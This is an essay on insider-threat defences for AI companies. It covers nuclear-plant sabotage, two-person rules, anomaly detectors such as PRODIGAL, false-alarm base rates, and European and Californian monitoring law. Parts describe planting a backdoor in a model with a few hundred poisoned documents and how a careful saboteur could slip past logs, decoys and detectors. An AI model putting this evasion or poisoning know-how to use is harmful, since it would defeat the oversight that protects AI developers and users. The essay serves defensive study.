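Police never found out who did it. BRF, citing the newspaper L'Echo, explained that the plant's magnetic badges did not consistently limit workers to the areas they needed and that there were too few cameras near the valve, so too many people could have been there. More than five years after the sabotage, prosecutors released a composite portrait of a suspect and asked the public for help (The Brussels Times, *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*). The authorities closed the file in 2022.

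In a book published for the tenth anniversary of the sabotage, the Belgian energy specialist Alex Polfliet argued that Doel had a security problem at the time. He pointed to two attempts to sabotage pumps in the preceding weeks, two workers who had left for Syria in 2012 to join Islamic State, and the dismissal of several employees over security concerns in the following months. BRF reports 60 dismissals. This is worrying, but it doesn't identify the saboteur, and nobody ever claimed responsibility.

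Belgium's nuclear regulator required changes at every nuclear power station in the country. According to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*, these included many more cameras, a modified badge system, extra checks on backup systems, and a "four eyes" rule that allowed employees into certain areas only in pairs.

Each measure addresses a different part of the failure at Doel. Working in pairs would have forced the saboteur to find an accomplice or get rid of a witness. Better badges and cameras might not have saved the turbine, since guards would have had only 37 minutes to notice and react, but they would have left police with far fewer suspects. At ByteDance, login records pointed to two people as soon as somebody checked. If researchers at an AI company share an administrator account, investigators would have the same trouble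 narrowing down suspects after an incident as they did at Doel, and giving everyone a separate account takes little effort.

### Lessons from past mistakes

Sabotage by nuclear workers is not new. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite an NRC study that found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 US reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, most of which it attributed to insiders. They also note that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Their guide grew out of a 2011 workshop that compared nuclear sites with banks, casinos, armies and intelligence agencies. It gives ten lessons, each about a mistake that organizations keep making:

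| Mistake | Example in the guide |
|---|---|
| Believing that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere | Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her in 1984 |
| Expecting background checks to solve the problem | A trusted Russian employee of many years stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium |
| Assuming that people will act on warning signs | Army officers gave Nidal Hasan good reviews before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood |
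| Ruling out conspiracies | A group of insiders tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian weapons facility in 1998 |
| Relying on one safeguard | Researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper seal that they tested, in about five minutes on average |
| Ignoring culture and discontented staff | Guards at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee had grown used to false alarms |
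| Forgetting that insiders know the defenses | The FBI spy Robert Hanssen searched the bureau's database for his own name |
| Assuming that staff follow the rules | Guards at Y-12 learned the details of mock attacks up to three weeks ahead |
| Worrying only about malicious acts | A CIA director handled secrets on an insecure computer connected to the internet |
| Preparing only to prevent an incident | The emergency plan for Fukushima called a severe accident practically unthinkable |

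The guide's clearest example of a two-person rule failing is a bank robbery. The vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help, and took £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing participant, but the court acquitted him. Vetting and monitoring are not much use against coercion like this, since almost anyone might give in to save their family. The risk of coercion is another reason to assign approvers at random, so that thieves can't identify the second approver in advance.

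Insiders can also get around a two-person rule by conspiring, which is more common than nuclear security experts seem to believe. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, in which groups of insiders accounted for about 10% of the crimes. But in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

Between 2002 and 2008, Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants, with unescorted access to non-vital areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told members of his union to look out if a holy war came. Behavioral observation rules required his coworkers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. In 2010, authorities in Yemen arrested him over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda and accused him of shooting a guard. Bunn and Sagan report no sabotage by him at the plants. But if coworkers didn't report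 remarks like these, an AI company can't expect researchers to report that a colleague seems tense.

In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 and reached the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several detectors on the way. But a new system had been giving ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and took it for construction work. The staff who cleared 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades had also stopped treating alerts as signs of a problem. A company that installs monitoring software should turn off alerts that never turn up a real problem.

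Bunn and Sagan's advice on discontented staff may be the cheapest in their guide to follow. They recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, recognition for good work, and dealing with bosses who bully. In one study of insider sabotage of computer systems, 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion or a dispute. By Tian Keyu's account, a working complaint procedure might have prevented the sabotage at ByteDance.

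The same study found that 97% of the saboteurs had worried supervisors or coworkers beforehand. The figure covers only people who went on to commit sabotage, so it doesn't measure how many employees worried their colleagues but never committed sabotage. The guide has a similar limit. Bunn and Sagan chose failures because failures are instructive, and their cases show how controls break, but they can't be used to estimate how often controls work. Bunn and Sagan also say that serious insider threats may well be rare in nuclear security.

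### Custom and evidence

This problem extends to personnel security in general. Martin and Mercer (2025) argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* that the field relies heavily on established customs and practices, many with little empirical support, and is immature compared with cybersecurity. They add in a shorter RUSI article, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, that practitioners struggle to identify valid signs that someone is becoming a threat. If they are right, the Human Reliability Program's list of 13 concerns reflects accumulated professional judgment more than testing.

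They also note that most known insiders turned against their employers after joining, while deliberate infiltrators are less common. Some of this pattern may come from vetting before hiring. If background checks keep out most people who arrive with bad intentions, those people never enter the statistics. The finding doesn't show how many there would have been without the checks, so it is weaker evidence against vetting, and for reviews that continue after hiring, than it first appears.

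Defenders of personnel security can point to *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of studies, including those of PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research center on personnel security. The paper says that understanding and prevention of some types of insider threat have improved, but that significant gaps remain. The two sides are not very far apart, because even the defenders don't claim that anyone has shown how much a yearly psychological interview reduces sabotage.

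It would be very hard to show that screening reduces sabotage. If one unscreened employee in 10,000 committed sabotage each year and screening halved that risk, we would expect 10 cases over ten years among 10,000 unscreened employees and 5 among 10,000 screened ones. But if screening had no effect and there were 15 cases in total, at least 10 would still fall in the unscreened group about 15% of the time. A decade of data on 20,000 people would therefore not establish whether screening works, and nobody will run the experiment because it would require putting 10,000 unscreened people to work on nuclear weapons.

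The program's stated purpose is to find people whose judgment or reliability may be impaired by illness, alcohol, drugs or something else, so the case for it does not depend entirely on catching saboteurs. A drunk technician handling a warhead is dangerous without meaning any harm, and a breath test detects drunkenness directly. Because the reviews happen every year, reviewers also have some chance of noticing when someone changes after joining. The possible harm is so large that even a small reduction in risk may justify a high cost.

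These are good arguments for screening people who handle bombs. They support drug and alcohol testing better than they support judgments about mood and character, where there is less to measure. The arguments are even weaker for screening AI researchers. A drunk researcher might launch a training job with the wrong settings, but tests and code review can catch that mistake without alcohol screening.

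### Why the rule works there, and what it costs

The two-person rule suits nuclear weapons because few tasks are critical and staff do them slowly, from written procedures. Both people know which step comes next, so either can notice a wrong one. If the second person is late, the work can usually wait. Walls and locks mark where the rule applies, and one person can't bypass it remotely. The rules also have legal or military force, so a manager in a hurry can't simply waive them, and staff know the conditions before they take the job.

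Little of this holds for training an AI model, because researchers make changes too often, and with too little idea of the right result, for a partner to follow. A few acts look more like nuclear work, such as replacing the model that the public uses and perhaps accessing stored weights. Anthropic already applies a form of two-party control to weight access.

Staffing is the most visible burden of the two-person rule. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or sickness. A post for two takes more than eight people. Working in pairs also causes delays, because a technician whose partner falls ill or is temporarily removed from duty has to wait for another qualified person, and a small team may not have one.

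Screening also takes away much of employees' privacy and is much more intrusive than the two-person rule. Someone in the Human Reliability Program has to disclose a prescription for depression, explain a week of sick leave to a doctor who works for the program, and accept that a supervisor may record money troubles or a bad temper. Colleagues are also obliged to report such things.

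## Anomaly detection tested on real employees

Supervisors at nuclear sites watch for changes in their colleagues' behavior. Some employers also use software to look for changes in how people use their computers. The software can cover thousands of employees at once, but most of the unusual behavior it finds is innocent.

### From a log entry to an alert

PRODIGAL is a detection system funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes its first tests. The data came from SureView, a commercial monitoring program on employees' workstations. It recorded about 1,000 events per person per day, including logins, file accesses, emails, instant messages, printing, web pages and running programs.

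PRODIGAL then summarized each person's daily activity as more than 100 numbers, called features. These included how many attachments the person emailed, how many computers they logged in to, and what share of their file activity involved removable drives.

These numbers have to be compared with a baseline. Copying 60 files to a USB stick is odd for an accountant who has never done it and normal for a technician who does it every week. The software can compare a day with the same person's other days to detect changes in habits. It can compare everyone's activity on the same day, which avoids flagging the whole company when a deadline keeps everyone late. It can also compare a person with a peer group, such as their department, to find someone who works differently from their colleagues. On this data, the best results came from ranking each number against the same person's other days.

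One of PRODIGAL's most successful detectors scored departures from the baseline by learning to tell real days from fake ones. It made the fake days by drawing each feature separately at random from the real data. In real data, people who print a lot may also open a lot of files, for example, and the fake days break such patterns. A real day that looks like a fake one gets a high score, even if none of its numbers is extreme.

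An analyst works down the list from the highest score, reads the records behind each one, and either closes the alert or passes it to investigators. The logs alone are often not enough to decide which to do. Senator and colleagues note that analysts may also need personnel records, project assignments and working hours to explain why somebody did something unusual.

### Fake crimes in real records

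The PRODIGAL researchers used records from about 5,500 people at a company they were not allowed to name. They had no known insiders to look for, so they assumed all the real activity was innocent. A separate team led by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote scenarios based on real cases and added invented actions to the records of suitable employees. The researchers received the answers only after submitting their results.

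In the main scenario, three employees conspired to steal their employer's intellectual property and start a rival company. The CERT team altered the records of 13 people in September 2012 and 6 in October. The additions were small, making up roughly half a percent of each chosen person's activity in October.

In these first tests, the best AUC (area under the curve) for ranking individual days was 0.979. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen insider day scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary day, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector would get 1. But the company had about 150,000 user-days a month, each being one person's activity on one day. At that AUC, an average of 2.1% of the ordinary days, or about 3,150, rank above an insider day.

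The counts near the top of the list are more useful to an analyst:

| Detector | Month | AUC | Insider days | In top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on fake days | September | 0.970 | 98 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Built for a ringleader stealing secrets | September | 0.806 | 98 | 9 | 43 | 48 |
| Trained on fake days | October | 0.979 | 44 | 2 | 5 | 37 |
| Built for a ringleader stealing secrets | October | 0.789 | 44 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

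The detector with the lower AUC would have been more useful to an analyst with time to read 500 user-days. It was built to find an employee who recruits others to steal secrets, a scenario close to the one the CERT team had inserted. It ignored many days that didn't fit that scenario.

One good lead can expose the rest of an insider's activity, so an analyst doesn't need to find every day of it. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the best detector for October ranked a day of activity from one group of conspirators 13th and a day from another group 17th. An analyst could have found both conspiracies among 5,500 people by reading the 17 top-ranked days, which is impressive. But the researchers knew which detector was best only after they saw the answers, and a different one was often best the next month.

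The researchers combined several detectors into one ranking so that they didn't have to guess which would work best. Over 16 months and 54 inserted cases, the combined ranking had an average AUC of 0.85, close to the 0.89 of the best detector picked each month with hindsight. This is good evidence that the method can find schemes its designers had not anticipated.

The test is weaker evidence about how the system would work in daily use. Goldberg and colleagues could not measure the false-alarm rate, because nobody knew whether any of the 5,500 people were really doing something wrong. Processing a month of data could also take about 20 days on the research system, so an analyst might not have seen an act from the first of the month until seven weeks later. A separate test version ran weekly. The scenarios were written for an ordinary office, and none involved tampering with the training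 of an AI model.

In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues (2014) warn that an insider can also change the baseline by beginning misconduct gradually, so that it looks like their normal activity.

### One real insider among 16,000

In *Validating an insider threat detection system*, Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues at Oxford tested a detector on the file-access logs of a multinational technology company with 16,000 employees. The company already knew of one insider, who had admitted the acts.

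For September and October 2014, the system raised 129,797 alerts about 4,129 people, or more than 2,100 alerts a day. If an analyst spent five minutes on each, the company would need 22 analysts working eight hours a day. The alerts about the insider were not among the 42,420 in the highest severity class.

On 29 September, the system raised 12 kinds of alert about the insider, covering the number of files, the hours, and differences from colleagues in the same role. No other employee set off so many kinds in such a short time. Counting the kinds of alert per person would have reduced an impossible workload to a short list. However, Agrafiotis and colleagues already knew whom to look for when they found this pattern, so they would need to test it on another insider before anyone could rely on it.

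### High scores on simulated employees

Few companies will share records like these, so most researchers use simulated ones. The standard choice is a series of datasets from CERT and the company ExactData, which generated them for the same DARPA program that funded PRODIGAL. The datasets simulate about 500 days of logs from a large organization, with a few insiders added.

Published scores on this data can be very high. Wizwand's *insider threat detection*, an online leaderboard, lists a method with 95.3% precision on version 4.2, meaning about 95 of every 100 flags were correct. There are three reasons to doubt that such a method would do as well in a real company.

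*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies and found that nearly half used version 4.2 of the CERT dataset, in which 70 of the 1,000 employees are insiders. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, which has 5 insiders among 4,000 employees. The paper calls the result a "performance bubble." The studies also rarely reported how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find an insider.

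Another limitation is that the simulated employees behave as the designers imagined. Glasser and Lindauer (2013), who made the data, say in *Bridging the Gap* that they chose most of the settings ad hoc because they had no comparable real records. In their simulation, an employee who is unhappy after layoffs becomes less punctual and uploads documents to Dropbox. A detector that learns to associate lateness with theft has learned the designers' theory, which may be wrong. Glasser and Lindauer recommend the data for checking that a system works as intended, but say it can't confirm theories about how real insiders behave. They also found it much cleaner than the real records that the program used later.

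The third is a poor match with AI companies. Version 6.2 has five scenarios. Four involve taking documents or other data, and in the fifth a system administrator steals a supervisor's password and sends an alarming mass email. None involves altering code or a dataset. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a paper introducing a newer simulated benchmark, adds that the CERT data contains no Slack threads or descriptions of code changes, which would be among the most useful records for spotting a suspicious change to a training pipeline.

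### Detectors built on language models

Newer detectors use language models to read the logs. This could suit an AI company, and Anthropic plans to have AI analyze its development records. But most published tests still use simulated employees. *Chimera* (2025) produces new data by having AI agents play the employees of companies, including a game developer. This can add realistic detail, but the agents may portray a saboteur no more accurately than the CERT designers did.

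In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) examines what these detectors measure. Angdembay wrote out each simulated employee's day as text and trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the days of employees with no recorded misuse. A new day received a higher anomaly score the worse the model predicted its text.

The text described each employee's actions and also the employee, including their place in the organization and simulated personality scores. The AUC was only 0.66 when the anomaly score covered all of this text, but rose to 0.84 when it covered only the actions. The personal details had made the detector worse because an unusual person could get a high score on an ordinary day. Leaving these details out of the score didn't fully remove their influence, since the model predicted the same actions less well when Angdembay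 attached another employee's profile to them.

Angdembay also tested explanations of the flags. A common method is to find patterns inside the model that are more active on days of misuse and present them as the reason for a high score. Removing five such patterns made the model worse at predicting what people did, but no more so on days of misuse than on normal days. So the model used the patterns, but they were not specific to misconduct. Analysts should treat explanations of a flag as guesses, however fluent they are.

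*ADR* (2026) reports rare figures from daily use, though its system looks for security problems in the sessions of AI agents, not human insiders. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems, 17% to be correct but harmless, mostly because the company's own security testers had caused them, and 49% to be false. The 34% is a good share, partly because the most common problem, exposed passwords and keys, happens fairly often. Sabotage by staff is presumably much rarer. Many of the false alerts came from complicated but legitimate work, such as analyzing large codebases, which AI researchers do all the time.

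### What a 1% error rate does

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff with privileged access, and one of them is a saboteur who is active for one month of the year. Its detector has a 90% chance of catching the saboteur in that month, and wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff each month. The company can expect:

- 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false flags a month, or about 120 a year
- 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 true flags a year
- 0.9 ÷ (120 + 0.9) ≈ 0.7% of the year's flags are true
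- 0.9 ÷ (10 + 0.9) ≈ 8% of the flags in the active month are true

The share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the base rate, which is the share of saboteurs in the population. On version 4.2 of the CERT data, the same detector would catch 63 of the 70 insiders and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 930 employees, so 87% of its flags would be correct, compared with only about 10% on version 6.2.

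These assumptions are generous. One of PRODIGAL's best detectors ranked all six employees whose October data had been altered in the top 5% of users, so an analyst might have had to examine up to 275 people to find them. And if a saboteur appears once every ten years instead of every year, the company will average about 1,200 false flags and 0.9 true ones per decade.

The US Department of Energy faced a similar problem when it used polygraphs to screen staff for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) presents a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, who take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, measured on the same scale as AUC. The council considered that accuracy better than anyone could expect from a real polygraph.

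| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

The sensitive setting flags 16% of loyal employees, while the strict one misses 8 of the 10 spies. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It accepted that the test might deter people or lead them to confess if they believed it worked.

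The council also explained that doctors can screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests because they either have a test far more accurate than the polygraph or can follow a positive result with a better one. The polygraph has no such follow-up. An AI company is in a better position if a flag points to a particular action, because someone can open the file and see what changed. Checking 120 flags a year at four hours each would take 480 hours, about a quarter of one analyst's time. But analysts who find nothing 119 times may barely look at the next flag, as happened with the alerts about Kerviel at Société Générale.

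If each month is independent, an innocent employee has an 11% chance of being flagged at least once in a year and a 45% chance in five years. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly because they work unusual hours or have unusual jobs. A company should therefore never treat a flag as evidence of guilt, and it should check the file before asking the employee or their manager about it.

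### Why researchers are hard to monitor, and what to look for

Research staff are hard to monitor with this kind of software. Agrafiotis and colleagues single out research and development departments, where working hours, emails and file accesses can change radically over time. A researcher may log in at 3 a.m. because a training run has crashed, launch a kind of job that is new to the company, or copy many terabytes of checkpoints to another cluster. For weeks after moving from collecting data to building graders, a researcher will look unusual compared with their own past behavior. Comparing researchers with their peers also helps less than usual, because a team of five people on five different projects is a poor guide to what is normal.

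The software may flag all of this and still miss the tampering. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, less than two megabytes of text in total. A researcher who adds that much to a shared dataset during working hours, from their usual computer, has done nothing unusual in volume or timing.

More promising signals come from comparing two records that should agree. They don't require a model of anyone's normal behavior:

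| Signal | What the software compares | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A change to a shared dataset with no linked task | The dataset's history and the list of planned work | Somebody made a quick fix and forgot the paperwork |
| A checkpoint that matches no recorded run | The file's fingerprint and the fingerprints saved during training | Somebody averaged two checkpoints or imported an outside model |
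| A disabled log | The expected flow of log entries and what arrives | A machine crashed or went in for maintenance |

The innocent causes are usually quick to check. If staff make 50,000 changes to shared datasets in a year and forget to link a task for 0.2% of them, the company gets 100 flags. It can resolve most of those in minutes by asking whoever made the change which task it was for, and it can ask this without accusing anyone.

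PRODIGAL offers some support for watching for tampering with the logs. Its designers wrote a detector for saboteurs that looked for signs such as attempts to disable the monitoring software or alter log files. On six of the seven inserted cases it was meant to match, it scored an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.69. On the seventh, in which an employee got around SureView's recording, it scored 0.95. One case is weak evidence, but we would expect this result because disabling monitoring leaves a gap and few employees have an innocent reason to do it.

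Senator and colleagues also found that the AUC of one detector fell from 0.970 to 0.793 when they removed the 29 features that varied least. They concluded that analysts who focus on a handful of obvious features will miss informative combinations of weak ones. That is a good reason not to rely on a short list of suspicious habits when looking for thieves. It applies less to a checkpoint with no recorded run, which is worth investigating whatever else its owner did that day.

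A company could also plant a decoy, such as a dataset that no project uses, and watch for anyone who edits it. People sometimes touch decoys by accident, so the company has to decide how many contacts justify an investigation. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical study of decoys, finds that the best threshold depends on how the harm an undetected malicious insider could do compares with the harm of accusing an innocent employee. Requiring more contacts doesn't always reduce false accusations, because the company may have to add decoys or watch for longer to catch as many malicious insiders, which gives innocent employees more chances to touch a decoy.

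A careful saboteur can avoid most of these signals by linking the poisoned data to a real task, using an approved training run and leaving the logs and decoys alone. The records will then all be consistent with each other, and the company will find the tampering only if somebody examines the data.

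## Workplace privacy and the effects of being watched

Monitoring software uses records of what people do at work. European law limits which of these records an employer may collect and how it may use them. The leading case concerns a Romanian sales engineer's chat messages.

### Bărbulescu v. Romania

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) concerns a private company in Bucharest that recorded an employee's messages. The company had asked the employee, Bogdan Bărbulescu, to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. Its rules banned personal use of its computers but did not mention monitoring. In early July 2007, it circulated a notice saying that it had dismissed a woman partly for using the internet privately, and that it would monitor and punish misconduct. Bărbulescu signed the notice between 3 and 13 July. The company started recording his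 messages on 5 July, possibly before he had signed.

On 13 July, the company asked him to explain charts showing that he used the internet more than his colleagues did. He replied that he used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes after its first request, the company sent him a second one with 45 pages of messages to and from his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August.

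Two Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In 2016, a seven-judge chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, with one judge dissenting. The court's 17-judge Grand Chamber then took the case and decided by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had failed to protect Bărbulescu's right to respect for his private life and correspondence. He had claimed almost €60,000 in lost pay and €200,000 for distress, but received only €1,365 in costs.

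The Grand Chamber did not forbid employers to read messages. The defendant was the Romanian state, and its courts were at fault because they had not asked the right questions. National courts should consider:

1. **Notice.** Did the employer tell staff beforehand that it might monitor them, and how?
2. **Extent.** Did it record only the flow of messages, or also their content? How many messages, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
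3. **Reasons.** Did it have a legitimate reason? Reading content needs a weightier one.
4. **Milder means.** Could it have achieved the same aim without reading everything?
5. **Consequences.** What happened to the employee, and did the employer use the results only for its stated aim?
6. **Safeguards.** Did anything stop the employer from reading content without prior notice?

The Romanian courts had mentioned risks such as damage to computers and leaks of trade secrets, but the Grand Chamber called these theoretical because nobody suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them. The European Court of Human Rights' *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017), a press release on the judgment, adds that an employer's instructions can't "reduce private social life in the workplace to zero."

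Six judges dissented jointly, but they largely accepted these principles and disagreed with the majority about how to apply them. Chatzinikolaou (2017), a legal scholar at Ghent University, cautioned that whether the ruling should reassure employees depends on its grounds, which are mostly procedural. An employer that gives clear notice and a specific reason may still be able to read many of its employees' communications.

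### Two measures at an AI company

Suppose an AI company in London wants to log every change to a training dataset, and also wants to read the private messages that researchers send on its chat system. The six questions give very different answers:

| Question | Logging dataset changes | Reading private messages |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Easy to give, and researchers already expect it | The company would have to announce that it reads content |
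| Extent | Work actions on one system | Anything a person writes, including about family and health |
| Reasons | A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, and the log shows who added them | A general worry that somebody might be disloyal |
| Milder means | Hard to think of any that would do the job | Several, including the dataset log |
| Consequences | Usually a question about a file | Possibly dismissal over something unrelated to security |
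| Safeguards | Limits on who can search the log by name | A specific suspicion, approval by a second person, and a record of each search |

The log should pass easily if the company uses it only for security. If a manager uses it to rank researchers by how many changes they make, the company is no longer using the results for its stated aim, and the fifth question becomes harder to answer.

Reading everyone's messages would probably fail a workplace privacy test. Reading a few of one researcher's messages could pass if the log showed that this person had added poisoned documents to a dataset, the company had warned staff in its policy that such a search was possible, and it looked only for messages about that dataset. Société Générale could have exposed Kerviel's forged emails with a search of about that size.

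### Data protection law in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights, on which Bărbulescu relied, binds states, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds employers directly. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including a log entry with a researcher's username. The UK has kept a similar law.

An employer needs a legal basis for collecting such data. Consent is a weak basis because it must be freely given, and employees may fear that refusing would make them look guilty or cost them their jobs. Most security monitoring relies instead on "legitimate interests", which requires the employer to have a lawful purpose, need the data for that purpose, and show that the employees' interests do not outweigh its own.

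If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for employees, the employer must also carry out an impact assessment before the monitoring starts. Systematic monitoring of employees usually requires one. The assessment describes the monitoring, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks to staff and the measures against them. National law can add further requirements. In Germany, for example, a works council elected by employees has a say over any technical system that can monitor their behavior.

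In December 2023, the French data protection regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million over its video surveillance and its use of data from warehouse workers' handheld scanners. CNIL called the monitoring system "excessively intrusive," according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024). According to EDPB's *Employee monitoring*, a summary from the board of European privacy regulators, one objection was that Amazon did not need every detail from each worker's scanner over the past month to plan and appraise the work.

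Amazon appealed and won part of its case. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted three indicators on 23 December 2025 that CNIL had found unlawful:

- The first flagged a worker who scanned two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing them, which may indicate a mistake.
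- The second recorded scanners that stayed idle for more than ten minutes.
- The third looked at activity just before and after scheduled breaks.

The court still found that Amazon had broken the law by keeping all its quality and productivity indicators for 31 days without showing why it needed each of them for that long. The court called this serious negligence. Enforcement Tracker's *Amazon France Logistique*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, also lists the penalty as €15 million.

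The ruling helps an AI company that wants narrow alerts, such as one for a disabled log, but the company has to justify retention separately for each kind of record. A backdoor might be discovered a year after somebody planted it, so the company has a good reason to keep a dataset's history for longer than 31 days. It has no comparable reason to keep a record of when each researcher's keyboard was idle.

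### AI that watches staff

If the monitoring software uses AI, the EU's AI Act may also apply. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. A detector that scores researchers by how unusual they are would probably count. A program that compares a checkpoint with its stored fingerprint would not, because it evaluates a file and may not be AI.

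An employer that uses a high-risk system must tell workers and their representatives before using it, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months unless other law, such as the GDPR, provides otherwise. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for workplace systems. On either timetable, an AI company that buys or builds a detector now should plan for them.

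Since February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company could argue that using such AI to find disgruntled researchers is a safety measure, but the argument is weak if the aim is to protect the company's models rather than anyone's health.

### The United States and California

Several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California, where employers have more freedom to monitor staff than in Europe. The main federal law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, bans the interception of electronic messages. But it makes exceptions for consent and for the provider of the system, which in practice let an employer read most of what staff write on company accounts. A line in the staff handbook often serves as notice. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice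 of electronic monitoring, but no general federal law requires an employer to try a less intrusive measure before monitoring staff.

Federal labor law gives some protection to employees who discuss pay and working conditions with each other, including on chat. It does not cover supervisors, so research leads with direct reports may have less protection than the people they manage.

California protects employees' privacy more strictly than most states. Its constitution gives people a right to privacy that they can enforce against private companies as well as the government. Recording a confidential call requires the consent of everyone on it. Since January 2023, the state's consumer privacy law has fully covered employees of large businesses. They have a right to know what data their employer collects about them and to ask for a copy. The employer may collect only data that is reasonably necessary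 and proportionate to its purpose.

State regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require a risk assessment for some automated profiling of employees. Assessments of existing systems are due by the end of 2027. Further rules apply from January 2027 where software replaces human judgment in decisions such as dismissals. In October 2025, the governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone.

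A company with offices in San Francisco and London can therefore either monitor its American researchers more heavily or apply the European rules to everyone. The second option is simpler, and since researchers in both offices usually work on the same datasets, a single set of logs would cover them anyway.

### What monitoring does to people

A measure can be legal and still do more harm than good. Two teams have combined many studies of electronic monitoring to see how it affects workers. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, covered 73 samples with 17,512 people. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, covered 70 samples. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The ranges in parentheses are 95%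 confidence intervals:

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Counterproductive behavior | No separate figure | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

The final journal version of the first analysis included more samples and reported the same figures as the second, 0.11 for stress and −0.01 for performance. The two analyses draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

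A correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress is small. If half of a large group were monitored, a randomly chosen monitored person would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring had no effect. But a company that monitors 1,000 people exposes all of them to this effect and sees no improvement in their work.

Ravid and colleagues also found that employees had better attitudes to work where monitoring was more transparent (0.24) and where they had more control over it (0.24), and worse attitudes where it was more invasive (−0.17). More invasive monitoring was also associated with poorer performance (−0.22), although this result is based on six samples and the interval barely excludes zero.

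The stated purpose also seemed to matter. Monitoring for safety or administrative reasons was associated with better performance on the main task (0.20), while monitoring without a stated reason was not (−0.05, not distinguishable from zero). Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference between purposes, so the evidence that limiting the purpose of monitoring helps is weaker than the evidence that openness helps.

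However, research has not shown that openness reduces stress. Ravid and colleagues had only two samples that tested this, too few to analyze. Stress rose by a similar amount under every kind of monitoring they could compare. A company that explains its monitoring well can expect researchers to resent it less, but they may not feel less stressed.

Security logging may be less stressful than these averages suggest. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation with stress of 0.27 where it gave workers feedback on their performance, and −0.02 where it did not. Monitoring was also most strongly linked to lower job satisfaction where workers got feedback (−0.31), then where they had performance targets (−0.25). A log of dataset changes gives no feedback and sets no targets. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a research overview, adds that monitoring is associated with worse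 outcomes when it is continuous or unpredictable.

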